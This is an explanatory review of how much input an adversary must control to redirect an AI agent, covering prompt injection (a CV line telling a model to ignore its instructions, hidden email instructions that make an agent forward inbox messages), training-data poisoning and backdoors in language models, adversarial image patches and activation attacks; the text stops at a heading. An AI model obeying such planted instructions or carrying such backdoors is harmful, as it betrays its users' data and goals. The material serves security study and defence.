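# How much of an agent's input an adversary must control to redirect it

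## What an agent takes in and how an adversary's part is measured

An AI agent is a model that reads material, chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code. The term has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal on a user's behalf. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, also requires that the system keep some record from one turn to the next and make multi-step plans. Under either definition, an agent reads a great deal that its user did not write, and some of the people who wrote it may want the agent to work for them instead. Security researchers have studied how much those people must write to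 redirect an agent, but they have used different units, which alone can make their answers look incompatible.

An agent runs in a loop. Software gives the model standing instructions, the user's request and any material the task needs. The model outputs the name of a tool and the inputs to pass to it. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the text the model has already read, and calls the model again. Everything the model reads during one run is its context. Context is measured in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word, so 10,000 tokens is about 7,500 words. Each pass through the loop makes the context longer, and much of the new text comes from outside sources.

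### Who can write to each channel

Before an agent runs, developers pretrain its model by adjusting it to predict text across a huge collection, most of it from the public web. They then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples that show how it should behave. Hostile material at either stage can change the model for everyone who uses it afterwards, while hostile material in the context affects a single run, unless the agent saves some of it to memory.

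| Channel | Who ordinarily writes it | How an adversary gets in | Usual unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Anyone who publishes on the web | Publishes pages, or buys web domains that a dataset lists | Tokens, documents |
| Fine-tuning data | Developers, contractors, people who rate answers | Joins the workforce that supplies examples | Examples |
| System instructions | The developer or the business that runs the agent | Needs a breach or a dishonest insider | Tokens |
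| User instructions | The user | Is the user, or persuades the user to paste something | Tokens |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can add to the collection | Adds a document that the search will select | Documents, tokens |
| Tool outputs | Website owners, email senders, service providers | Edits a page, sends a message, supplies a hostile tool | Tokens |
| Images | Photographers, websites, anyone in front of the camera | Alters the file or the scene | Pixels |
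| Stored memory | The agent, in earlier runs | Plants text that the agent saves | Entries, tokens |

Tampering with pretraining data is more practical than it sounds. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks maintained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that publishers of training sets may distribute a list of web addresses and leave others to download the pages. Someone who buys one of the listed domains can then replace what it serves. Fine-tuning data is harder to reach. Outside contractors often supply it, and an adversary could be among them, but there has been much less research on how feasible that is.

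During a run, the power that matters most is what Vassilev and colleagues call resource control, the ability to alter a document, web page or other source that the model will read. It can be very easy to get, since a stranger can email an agent's user without any access to the agent's software. Retrieval, which selects a few documents from a large collection for the model's context, gives a similar opportunity to anyone who can add to the collection. The model also reads a description of what each tool does, in addition to the results the tool returns, and Chu describes hostile providers who hide instructions in these descriptions.

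Memory allows text that an agent stores at one time to affect what it does later. Chu distinguishes the conversation in progress, a store that lasts for one session, a store that lasts across sessions, and learned habits of tool use. A document that an agent reads during a routine web search can leave a line in the long-term store and influence an unrelated session weeks later. Someone who inspects only the later session will not find the document.

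### The attacks by name

An adversarial patch is a confined region of an image that someone has altered so that a model misreads the whole image. The patch can be a physical object. Vassilev and colleagues include among their examples printed eyeglass frames that make a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else.

Data poisoning means placing hostile examples in a model's training data. For example, an adversary might fill a public code collection with samples that share a security flaw, so that a coding assistant trained on it suggests code with the same flaw.

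A backdoor is behaviour that an adversary plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In the NIST glossary's example, the trigger is a square of white pixels, and the model gives any picture containing it the label the adversary chose but labels other pictures normally. To use a backdoor, an adversary usually needs access to some of the training data and to the later input that must carry the trigger. A count of poisoned examples measures only the access to training data.

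Prompt injection means placing instructions in material an agent reads to displace the user's instructions. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives the example of an employer who asks a model to summarise a job candidate's strengths and weaknesses from a CV. The candidate has added a line telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and report that this candidate is the best fit. Early work assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that a third party could attack remotely by planting instructions in data that an application was likely to retrieve, and demonstrated this against Bing's chat service.

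The CV trick can work because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database executes text that a visitor typed into a form. In both cases, nothing in the input reliably marks which words are commands.

### Share, count, position and authority

The share controlled is the adversary's part of an input divided by the whole input. The count controlled is the number of pixels, tokens, documents or examples that the adversary writes. People often quote only the share, but readers can't interpret it without knowing which units were counted and what total they were divided by.

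The adversary's share of the input varies widely across three cases that recur in the research. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 5% of an image of 224 by 224 (2,500 of 50,176 pixels). An instruction of 100 tokens makes up 1% of a context of 10,000 tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted 250 documents averaging 1,680 tokens each, which made up 0.00016% of the training set (420,000 of 260 billion tokens).

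The shares in that list can't be meaningfully compared, because a pixel in one picture, a token in one reading and a token in a training set are different things, and a model processes them in different ways. Poisoning has the smallest share, some 30,000 times smaller than the patch's, but the largest absolute count, with 420,000 units against 2,500 for the patch and 100 for the injected instruction.

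The denominator can mislead even when the unit stays the same. Suppose the 100-token instruction sits on a 500-token web page, one of five pages that the agent has retrieved. The instruction makes up 20% of its page and 1% of the context, and the adversary controls 20% of the retrieved documents. If the agent keeps working until its context reaches 50,000 tokens, the same instruction makes up only 0.2% of the context. An adversary's share of training data also depends on the size of the training set. The 420,000 tokens are 0.0035% of the data for the smallest model in the same experiment, about 22 times their share for the largest.

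Some published figures lack a unit. In slides from 2025, Vassilev says that poisoning about 0.001% of data can induce failures, but does not specify whether that means tokens, documents or examples, or in what collection. If it means tokens, the amount would be 2.6 million in a set of 260 billion. Units also matter for certificates, which are proofs that an output cannot change while the adversary controls no more than a stated amount. A certificate that covers a number of pixels gives no guarantee against an adversary who controls a number of documents.

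Position is where the hostile material sits, which share and count don't measure. A patch may cover the main object or a corner of the background, an injected instruction may come first or last in the context, and poisoned examples may arrive early or late in training. An experimenter can vary position while holding share and count fixed.

Authority is the rank that a model's training gives to a source. OpenAI trains its models to put system instructions above the developer's, the developer's above the user's, and the user's above anything a tool returns. When this training works, 100 tokens from the developer outweigh the same 100 tokens on a web page, but it does not always work. Chu argues that most agent software undermines the ranking by feeding tool results back into the context without marking how far to trust them. This is again a shared-channel problem, because tool results enter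 the same context as instructions. Chu traces every tool-level attack in a survey of 116 papers to this failure, though a single author classified the papers, so that claim deserves some caution.

A ranking of instructions also leaves out material that has no authority to command an agent but can still serve as evidence. OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, keeps a chain of command for conflicting instructions. It also explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A false note in an agent's memory that the user prefers a certain supplier may therefore determine which supplier the agent buys from, even though the note is not an instruction.

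### What counts as success

An adversary who redirects an agent makes it produce an outcome the adversary chose, while one who degrades it only makes it perform worse. In an example of redirection from the Frontier Model Forum, an email from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions, and the user's email agent collects sensitive messages from the inbox and forwards them to the attacker. Planted text that makes an agent do a long, pointless task before it answers only degrades it. NIST's taxonomy similarly separates integrity violations, where the output serves the attacker's objective, from availability breakdowns, where users cannot get timely and reliable service.

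Degrading a model's performance is usually easier than redirecting it. If a classifier sorts pictures into ten categories, an adversary who wants any mistake can accept nine results, while one who wants a particular mistake can accept only one. A patch large enough to cause some mistake may therefore be much too small to cause a chosen one. Some attacks are borderline. A backdoor that makes a model write gibberish on cue, as in the 250-document experiment, produces an outcome the adversary chose, but this is far from making an agent transfer money.

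The attack success rate is the fraction of trials in which the adversary's chosen outcome occurs. It should be compared with a baseline, the rate at which the same outcome occurs with no attack. Suppose a hiring agent picks one of five candidates, and the one with the doctored CV wins 60% of trials. If that candidate wins 20% of trials with an honest CV, the attack raised the rate by 40 percentage points. If the candidate is the strongest and wins 55% with an honest CV, the attack raised it by only five.

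The natural way to measure a backdoor's effect is to compare the model's behavior on the same prompts with and without the trigger. Souly and colleagues do this, and for some of their backdoors they also test a phrase that resembles the trigger. If the model misbehaves on that phrase too, it has learned a less specific trigger than the adversary intended, and testers are more likely to find the backdoor by accident.

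### Three hypotheses

An attack may succeed only if the adversary controls some minimum share of what a model takes in. Enough honest material would then dilute the hostile material and protect the model. Earlier research on poisoned pretraining assumed this, and one study gave the adversary 0.1% of the training data. In a set of 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. The adversary would need more documents as training sets grew, so the largest models would be the safest.

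Perhaps an attack instead needs a minimum number of the adversary's documents, however much other text surrounds them. One reason to expect this in training is that larger models train on more clean data but also learn from fewer examples, and the two effects might cancel. Larger training sets would then favour the adversary, since they offer more places to insert the same number of documents.

Alternatively, success may depend mainly on content and placement. An attacker can take over a badly built database by entering one short line in the right field of a web form, but even ten thousand lines would do nothing in the wrong field. If agents are similar, then beyond some trivial amount, neither the share nor the count of hostile inputs predicts much, and success depends on the wording of the hostile material, its position and the authority of its source.

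These hypotheses make different predictions if an experiment varies one thing at a time. If the adversary's material stays fixed and everything else grows tenfold, the success rate should fall sharply if it depends on share and hold steady if it depends on count. If both amounts stay fixed and only the wording or position changes, a large change in success suggests that content and placement matter. Many experiments cannot separate share from count because they change both at once, as when every image is the same size and the patch gets bigger.

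Each hypothesis allows success to rise gradually rather than at a sharp threshold. If it does, the question is which quantity it rises with. The answer may also differ between channels, because a model learns from training data through small adjustments over a very large number of examples, while a single sentence in its context can change what it does next.

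## What theory says about small amounts of hostile input

Mathematical results lend some support to all three hypotheses, because each fits a different situation. If honest and hostile material bear on the same question and a system weighs them together, the adversary's share of the material tends to determine the outcome. If the honest material is irrelevant to what the adversary wants, a fixed number of hostile examples may be enough, however much honest data there is. Some systems pick out a few inputs and largely ignore the rest, and a single hostile item with the right features can redirect them.

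### Averages and malicious errors

The breakdown point of a statistical estimate is the smallest share of the data that someone must replace to move the estimate as far as they like. If 1,000 measurements have a mean of 50, changing one of them from 50 to 50,050 moves the mean to 100. A large enough false value can move the mean anywhere, even if it is only one value in a million. A median is much harder to move. If an adversary replaces 100 of the 1,000 values with enormous ones, the median only moves to about the 56th percentile of the honest values. The median stays within the range of the honest values until the adversary controls about half the data.

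An adversary who controls a single value can shift a mean by any amount only because that value can be as large as they want. If a program first forces every value to lie between 0 and 100, one value in 1,000 can shift the mean by at most 0.1, and an adversary who wants to shift it by 10 needs at least 10% of the data. With such limits, the adversary's influence depends on the share of the data they control. This matters for machine learning because training adds up a correction from every example. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, cite an earlier proof that someone who controls one element of a sum, and knows all the others, can give the sum any value.

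Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied what a learning algorithm can achieve when an adversary supplies some of its examples. Each example is honest with probability 1 − η. Otherwise the adversary, who knows the true rule and the algorithm's internal state, can supply anything. They proved that, for essentially any kind of rule, no algorithm can reliably get its error rate below ε if η is ε/(1 + ε) or more. For an error rate of 5%, the limit on η is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%.

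A simple case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose two candidate rules disagree about only one input, which appears in 5% of honest examples. Out of 10,000 examples, 476 are hostile and 9,524 are honest, and about 476 of the honest ones show the disputed input. The adversary uses every hostile example to show the same input with the opposite label. The algorithm now has equal evidence for both rules, so it can't tell which is correct, however much computing power it has. More data doesn't help either, because with 10 million examples both counts would be a thousand times larger and still equal. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* describes the limit as well known and independent of the number of examples.

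Algorithms can come fairly close to this limit if computing time doesn't matter. A brute-force search for the rule that agrees with the most examples achieves an error rate proportional to η (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*). For algorithms that must run in a reasonable time, the choice of which examples to corrupt can matter more than how many. Blanc and colleagues compared an adversary who corrupts a random subset of the examples with one who sees the whole data set before choosing. They proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that for some learning problems the second adversary can defeat every efficient algorithm by corrupting a hundredth of the share that an efficient algorithm could tolerate from the first. The ratio can be made arbitrarily large. These problems are specially constructed, and their distribution of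 inputs is fixed in advance. If an algorithm has to work for every distribution, the two adversaries are essentially equivalent.

All of this concerns attacks that degrade a model by raising its error rate on ordinary inputs. An adversary who plants a backdoor wants to leave that rate unchanged and change the output on a few unusual inputs. The balancing argument suggests that this could take very little data. If an input makes up one in a million examples, the adversary needs to supply only about one example in a million to match the honest evidence about it, and if the input never occurs in honest data, there is no such evidence to match.

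### The lethal dose conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) conjectures a limit on how many poisoned examples any defence can tolerate. Let n be the number of clean examples that the most data-efficient learner needs to give the right answer on a particular input. In a training set of N examples, the limit for that input is about N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. If n is 1,000, the limit is about 1,000 poisoned examples in a set of a million and about 10,000 in a set of 10 million, which is 0.1% of the set in both cases.

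Intuitively, a learner needs a clean sample of n examples to understand the task. If one in every n examples is hostile, a random draw of n will contain one hostile example on average. Wang and colleagues also give a more formal argument. They consider two possible worlds whose training data differ in only 0.1% of examples but which call for different answers. A learner needs on the order of 1,000 examples to tell which world it is in, and an adversary can make one world's data look exactly like the other's by changing 0.1% of it. The number of examples the learner needs is inversely related to the fraction the adversary must change because both depend on how much the worlds differ.

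Wang and colleagues proved the rule for three artificial tasks. In the first, a learner has to match k clearly separate groups of inputs to k labels. This takes about k clean examples, and poisoning about 1/k of the data defeats any defence. In the second, the learner has to memorise labels for m unrelated inputs, which takes about m clean examples, and the adversary has to poison about 1/m of the data. In the third, the learner has to classify points from overlapping bell-shaped clusters. As the overlap grows, the learner needs more examples and the adversary needs fewer. The rule remains a conjecture beyond such cases.

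The conjecture also assumes a strong adversary, who knows the distribution of clean data and can remove examples as well as add them. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates the effect of attacks meant to lower a model's overall performance. The conjecture treats each test input separately, but one set of poisoned examples may be unable to cause errors on many inputs at once. This matters less for redirection, because an adversary with a specific aim may care about only one input.

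It is less clear whether the conjecture covers a trigger that never appears in clean data, because n has no obvious value. If the learner has prior information that the trigger is irrelevant, it needs no more clean examples than it would without the trigger, and its tolerance grows with the data set. Without that information, no number of clean examples can determine what the trigger means, so n is effectively infinite and N/n is zero. The theorems do not cover triggers. The nearest proved case is the memorisation task, in which the tolerable share shrinks towards zero as each input gets rarer. Even where the conjecture applies, it only limits the best possible defence, and ordinary training could fail with much less hostile data.

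Under the conjecture, a learner that needs fewer clean examples can tolerate more poisoned ones. Defences that train many models on separate parts of the data and let them vote rely on this. But a data-efficient learner may also pick up the adversary's rule from a few examples, and this could matter more when no honest data contradicts the trigger.

### Triggers that clean data leave alone

In some simple models, a fixed number of poisoned examples is provably enough to plant a backdoor. Manoj and Blum (2021) give the example of a spam filter in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. An adversary takes typical spam, adds an unobtrusive mark, labels it "not spam" and gets it into the training set. Manoj and Blum analyse a learner that looks for any rule fitting all its training examples, in a setting where the clean data leave at least one feature unused. If the mark appears in that feature,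 the learner can fit both the correct rule for clean data and the adversary's rule for marked spam.

The number of marked examples the theorem requires depends on the complexity of the model and the success rate the adversary wants, but not on the number of clean examples. The hostile share can therefore shrink towards zero as clean examples are added. The number of marked examples may still be large. For a linear classifier with 1,000 input features and an adversary who wants 95% success, it is about 20,000, up to a constant factor.

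The attack needs a model with spare capacity. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) proves that no backdoor of this kind can succeed if the model cannot memorise anything beyond the true rule. Large neural networks are unlikely to have this protection because they can memorise a great deal. The learner's method also matters. Manoj and Blum showed that if a linear learner requires a gap between the two classes that is wider than the mark, enough marked examples make a perfect fit impossible, which would alert the developer to a problem.

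Peinemann and colleagues went further and proved that one poisoned example can be enough. Their adversary does not see the other training examples and knows only general facts, such as how many there are and how large they can be. If the adversary picks a random direction, the poisoned example has to outweigh whatever the clean examples contribute in that direction, much as one huge value can move a mean. The size that the proof requires grows at least in proportion to the number of clean examples. If the clean data never use the chosen direction, the poisoned example for a linear classifier only has to be larger than 1/√C, where C is the weight that training gives to errors compared with keeping the model simple. The number of clean examples does not appear in this formula.

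That result depends on the learner adding up its errors over all the examples. If it averaged them instead, C would shrink as the data set grew, and the poisoned example would have to grow with the square root of the number of clean ones. With 100 times as much data, the adversary would need an example ten times as large. Peinemann and colleagues also did not study whether a filter would detect such an example, though its unusual size should make it easy to spot.

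Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculated how strong a trigger an adversary needs when poisoning a given share of the data. They studied a single artificial neuron that sorts points from two bell-shaped clusters. The adversary takes a share π of one cluster, shifts those points in a fixed direction and gives them the wrong label. The shift is the trigger, and its distance is the trigger's strength. For a given success rate, the strength needed is proportional to π^(−1/2) if the neuron can only weigh its inputs, and to π^(−1/4) if it can also learn a feature that detects the trigger. If the data set grows a hundredfold while the number of poisoned points stays fixed, the trigger must be ten times as strong in the first case but only about 3.2 times as strong in the second. On simulated data with the statistics of handwritten digits, when 1% of one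 class was poisoned, the same trigger succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without it.

Seddik and Seddik offer this as a mechanism for Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of documents needed to poison a language model stays nearly constant as training sets grow. It explains only part of that finding. In both of their formulas, a trigger of fixed strength requires a fixed share of poisoned examples, so the number of poisoned examples would have to grow in proportion to the data. Feature learning makes it easier to compensate for a small share with a stronger trigger, but the share still matters. It is also unclear what would make a phrase a stronger trigger.

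Training with a stronger trigger can make an attack less successful. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) considered an adversary who can choose any trigger strength during training but has a fixed strength later, such as someone with a sticker of a certain size to put on a stop sign. As the training trigger got stronger, attack success rose to a peak and then fell, both in their equations and in an image-recognition network with 5% of its training data poisoned. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned examples so easy to classify that they soon stop influencing the model.

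Flynn and colleagues also proved that, for one common measure of error, the best direction for a trigger is the one in which clean data vary least. Seddik and Seddik's formula gives the same result, although they state the opposite at one point in their text. An unused feature is the extreme case because clean data do not vary there at all.

Such directions are easy to find when inputs have many dimensions. Two random directions in a space of p dimensions are nearly at right angles, and the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√p. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions, which gives a cosine of about 0.003. Manoj and Blum proved that if the data occupy few enough of the dimensions, a random trigger will probably work, even if the adversary does not know which dimensions those are.

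### Selection instead of averaging

Training combines many examples into one set of parameters, but at run time a model can concentrate on a small part of its context. Language models do this through attention, which determines how much each token contributes when the model processes another one. An operation called softmax turns each token's score into a weight by raising e to the power of the score and dividing by the total, so that the weights add up to 1. Attention still takes an average over the tokens, but the weights depend exponentially on the scores.

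Suppose one hostile token scores δ above each of the other n − 1 tokens, which all have equal scores. Its weight is

e^δ / (e^δ + n − 1)

In a context of 10,000 tokens, a plain average would give the hostile token a weight of 0.01%. With δ = 10, softmax gives it 69%. If the context grows to a million tokens, the weight falls to about 2%, but raising δ by about 4.6 restores it to 69%, because e^4.6 is about 100, which offsets the hundredfold increase in honest text.

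The hostile share of the input still matters in this calculation. If k of n tokens are hostile and each scores δ above the rest, the ratio of hostile to honest weight is e^δ × k/(n − k), where k/(n − k) is the ratio of hostile to honest tokens. An adversary can therefore make up for a small share with a high score. Adding 4.6 to the score of one hostile token has about the same effect as writing 100 hostile tokens at the original score, and it may require only better wording.

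This calculation is an illustration, not a model of an agent. Real language models run many attention calculations in many layers, and their scores have practical limits. If one honest token also scores 10 above the rest, the hostile token's weight falls from 69% to 41%. Attending to an instruction also doesn't mean obeying it, since a model may need to attend closely to a suspicious instruction to refuse it. The calculation only shows that a longer context does not necessarily protect a model in proportion to its length.

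Retrieval selects more abruptly. If a search keeps the five best matches, each document makes up either a fifth of what the model receives or none of it. A hostile document in the top five stays there no matter how many poorer matches are added to the collection.

### Small changes in high dimensions

An adversary may also make many small changes to an input that add up. Consider a score that multiplies each of an image's 150,528 numbers by either +1 or −1 and adds the results. If someone randomly raises or lowers each number by 0.01, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by about 4. If an adversary who knows the signs chooses the direction of each 0.01 change so that they all raise the score, it rises by about 1,505. Real networks are not this simple, but the example shows how changes too small to see could have a large effect.

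The same score can show when a small region might outweigh everything else, which depends on how much the honest numbers push in the same direction. Suppose each number moves the score by 1, and the honest ones push it up or down at random. Their total is typically around 388, so an adversary who controls about 388 numbers, or 0.26% of the image, can cancel it. If the image becomes four times larger, the typical total doubles, so the adversary needs twice as many numbers but half the share of the image. If the honest numbers all push the same way, as they might when most of the picture shows one object, the adversary needs about half the image.

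Fort (2023) makes a related argument from geometry in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*. In one common dataset of small images, each image has 3,072 dimensions and there are only ten classes. With so many directions to move in and so few classes, a typical image is likely to lie close to regions belonging to every other class. If there are more possible outputs than dimensions the adversary controls, most outputs will no longer be close by. This prediction is hard to test on image classifiers because they have few possible outputs, so Fort used language models, which have an enormous number of possible outputs when they write several tokens.

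### Fort's scaling law

Fort's attacks mostly changed a model's activations, the lists of numbers into which it converts each token before processing it. The aim was to make the model continue a text with an exact sequence of randomly chosen tokens. Fort proposed that the longest sequence an attacker can dictate is

t_max = κfa/n, where κ = dp/(χ log₂ V)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
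| t_max | Longest output, in tokens, that the attacker can dictate in half of attempts | About 26 |
| a | Number of tokens whose activations the attacker controls | 1 |
| f | Fraction of those tokens' activation numbers that the attacker controls | 1 |
| n | Number of different texts on which the same change must work at once | 1 |
| κ | Attack multiplier: output tokens dictated per token attacked | About 26 |
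| d | Activation numbers per token | 512 |
| p | Bits used to store each number | 16 |
| V | Number of different tokens in the model's vocabulary | 50,000 |
| χ | Attack resistance: bits of input needed to determine one bit of output | 20 |

The formula for κ compares the information an attacker controls with the information needed to choose the output. An attacker who controls one token's activations controls 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits. Choosing one output token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. If each bit of output takes 20 bits of input, one output token takes about 312 bits, so the attacker can choose about 8,192/312, or 26, output tokens. The law depends on the number of tokens the attacker controls and does not include the amount of other text in the input.

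Fort measured κ in eight models with between 33 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and calculated χ from it. In the five models from the Pythia family, χ was between 15 and 25. The smallest of these had 512 activation numbers per token, and one attacked token could control about 24 output tokens, close to the example above. The other three models had χ values from 27 to 49, although Fort describes the resistance as remarkably constant. Two of them, Phi-1 and Phi-1.5, had the same number of parameters and the same d, but their attack multipliers were 43 and 78. The largest Pythia model had a smaller multiplier than the second largest, although the law predicts a multiplier 25% larger. The results support the proportionality between a and t_max better than they support a universal resistance.

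An attacker who can only write text has much less power than one who can change the model's activations. Fort tested this on the smallest Pythia model by replacing tokens at the start of a random 40-token context, trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. Dictating one output token required about 12 replaced tokens, and dictating four required about 33. Averaged over the tests, the attacker needed roughly eight tokens for each output token. Changing activations was about 200 times as effective per token, mainly because a token's activations carry far more bits than the choice of a token does. Per bit, the effectiveness of the two methods was within a factor of three.

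Fort also varied the distance between the attacked token and the output, which comes close to a direct test of dilution. With up to 100 tokens of random text in between, the attack did not weaken. Beyond that, it weakened in proportion to the logarithm of the distance. At 2,000 tokens, an attacker controlling one token's activations could still dictate about eight output tokens, a third of the original number. Between 100 and 2,000 tokens, the attacker's share of the context fell about twentyfold but the effect fell only threefold, so dilution weakened the attack much less than it would if influence were proportional to share. This was a single experiment on a model with 70 million parameters, and the attacker had access to its activations.

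Such access is unusual, though Fort notes that some systems insert images or retrieved documents into a model as activations. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, found a similar gap between activations and text in more capable models. They optimised the numbers representing a single extra token so that a reasoning model would keep thinking without reaching an answer. On 50 maths problems, a model with 8 billion parameters ran to its 4,000-token limit every time, compared with 2% of the time without the attack. The attack stopped working when they replaced the optimised numbers with those of the nearest real token, so they had to plant a backdoor in the model to make it work from text. The experiment did not vary the number of attacked tokens or the length of a dictated output, so it did not test Fort's law.

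The figure of eight tokens per output token may also greatly understate what an adversary can do with ordinary language. Fort's targets were random sequences, which the model's training did not make likely. Someone attacking an agent rarely needs an exact sequence and can use behavior the model has already learned. If the model complies, a ten-token request to copy out a document already in the context can determine thousands of tokens of output.

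## Experiments with altered image regions

Images are convenient for testing whether an adversary's influence depends on the share of the input they control, because experimenters can count the controlled pixels exactly. Attacks on image classifiers generally succeed more often as the altered area grows. But the area needed can range from a single pixel to a large part of the picture, depending on which pixels the adversary chooses, how much they can change them and whether they need a particular wrong answer. In attacks on agents that read screenshots, altering the same share of the screen has produced success rates from 0% to 100%.

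### How an adversary makes a patch

An adversary who has a model's parameters can calculate how changing each pixel would affect the probability of any class. To attack one picture, they repeatedly adjust its pixels in whichever direction makes their chosen class more likely. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, extended this method to make a patch that works in pictures the adversary has never seen. They pasted the patch into many photographs at random positions, sizes and angles, and adjusted it to raise the average log probability of the target class. In symbols, they looked for the patch

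p* = argmax_p E[log P(target | A(p, x, l, t))]

Here A(p, x, l, t) is the photograph x with the patch p transformed by t, such as a rotation, and pasted at location l. E is the average over random photographs, locations and transformations, so the patch's effect can't depend on a particular background or position. The patch replaces the pixels it covers, and its pixels can differ from the originals by any amount.

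Brown and colleagues suggest that such patches work because a classifier has to give one label to a picture that may contain several objects. It learns to pick out the most salient one, and a patch can be more salient than any real object. Similarly, in a softmax calculation, one token with a high enough score can outweigh thousands of others. Brown and colleagues expected a system that labels each object separately to label the patch a toaster and everything else correctly.

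Their main experiment used patches designed to make classifiers report a toaster. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random locations in 400 test photographs. They tested patches on the classifiers used to make them, and also made a patch using four classifiers and tested it on a fifth. As a control, they pasted in an ordinary picture of a toaster. Success rose with size, but the optimised patches were far more effective than the toaster picture. They published the results as a plot without a table of values, so the experiment is better evidence of which attacks work best than of the exact size at which success levels off. Because all the photographs were prepared for the same classifiers, the patch's share of the image and its pixel count rose together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

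Brown and colleagues also changed a classifier's output with a printed patch. The classifier labeled a photo of a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence, but as a toaster with 99% confidence when they put the patch beside the banana. The patch was less effective against a phone app they had not used to make it, and worked there only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture.

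### Changing a few pixels or all of them

A patch makes large changes to a few pixels. An adversary can instead change many pixels, each by less than a small limit ε, and rely on the combined effect.

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) tested attacks that changed only one pixel, to any colour. The attacks needed the probabilities the classifier gave to each class, but not its parameters. The search began with 400 candidate changes, each with a position and a colour. For up to 100 rounds, it generated variations and kept the ones that worked better.

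The paper's main tests used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. Each picture has 1,024 pixels, so one pixel is about 0.1% of it. On pictures that the classifiers had labelled correctly, changing one pixel caused some mistake in 23% to 35% of cases, depending on the classifier. It caused a particular mistake chosen in advance in only 4% to 6% of attempts. The paper also reports success rates of 64% to 73% for causing any mistake on a noisier version of the dataset, but those rates include pictures that the classifiers had misclassified before any pixel was changed.

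Changing more pixels raised the success rate, with diminishing returns. On the noisier pictures, one pixel produced the chosen class in 20% of attempts on one classifier, and three pixels did so in 41%. Five pixels achieved 44%, but the paper is inconsistent about whether that test used the same classifier, so it is unclear how much the benefit of extra pixels had shrunk. Su and colleagues also compared their attack with two earlier methods for which any mistake counted as success. One changed about 30 pixels, or 3% of the picture, and succeeded 98% of the time. The other made small changes to all 1,024 pixels and succeeded 91% to 94% of the time. On these small pictures, success was close to its maximum when the adversary controlled about 3% of the pixels.

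The single-pixel attack also worked on 16% of 150 larger pictures, each 227 by 227 pixels. One pixel is about 0.002% of such a picture, a fiftieth of its share in CIFAR-10, but the success rate fell by a much smaller factor. This is weak evidence against dilution because the classifier was also different. It labelled only 57% of unaltered pictures correctly, and it had about 1,000 classes to confuse instead of ten.

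In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) measured the trade-off between the number of values an adversary can alter and the size of each change. Their largest experiment used 10,000 pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, each with 150,528 colour values. For each picture, they chose a random subset of these values and let the adversary change each one by at most ε. The adversary's success rate dropped significantly only when it controlled less than about 10% of the values, or roughly 15,000.

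That 10% is not a fixed threshold, because Godfrey and colleagues found that success depended almost entirely on one quantity:

ε × (number of values controlled / total number of values)

An adversary's success rises smoothly with the share of input values it controls multiplied by the limit on how much it can change each one. Changing every value by one brightness level is about as effective as changing a tenth of them by ten levels. If the limit applies instead to the square root of the sum of the squared changes, success depends on that limit times the square root of the share. An adversary that controls a hundredth of the values then needs a limit ten times as high as one that controls them all. Both formulas follow from a simple weighted sum of the input values.

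Godfrey and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success, so these figures describe attacks that only degrade a classifier. They also included pictures that the classifier got wrong without an attack. The classifier was about 73% accurate, so the success rate would have been around 27% with no attack.

Choosing the values at random makes the adversary look weaker than one who can choose where to attack. Colour values usually have 256 levels, so changing 0.1% of them by the maximum amount would be comparable to changing every value by a quarter of a level. Su and colleagues' single pixel had more effect than this comparison would suggest because they searched for unusually sensitive pixels. When they tried pixels and colours at random on the noisier pictures, success fell from 64% to 16% for one classifier, but only from 69% to 50% for another.

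Godfrey and colleagues used pictures of a single size within each dataset, so their experiments can't separate the effect of the share of pixels an adversary controls from the effect of their number. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) varied the resolution and tested attacks that spread a small change over the whole picture. On one dataset, as pictures grew from 64 to 400 pixels a side, the average squared change needed fell about 15-fold for causing any mistake and about 26-fold for causing a chosen one. A chosen mistake needed 3.8 times as much squared change as any mistake at the lowest resolution, but only 2.25 times as much at the highest. The adversary could alter the whole picture at every resolution, so a larger share can't explain why attacks became easier as the number of pixels rose.

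### Altered pixels on an agent's screen

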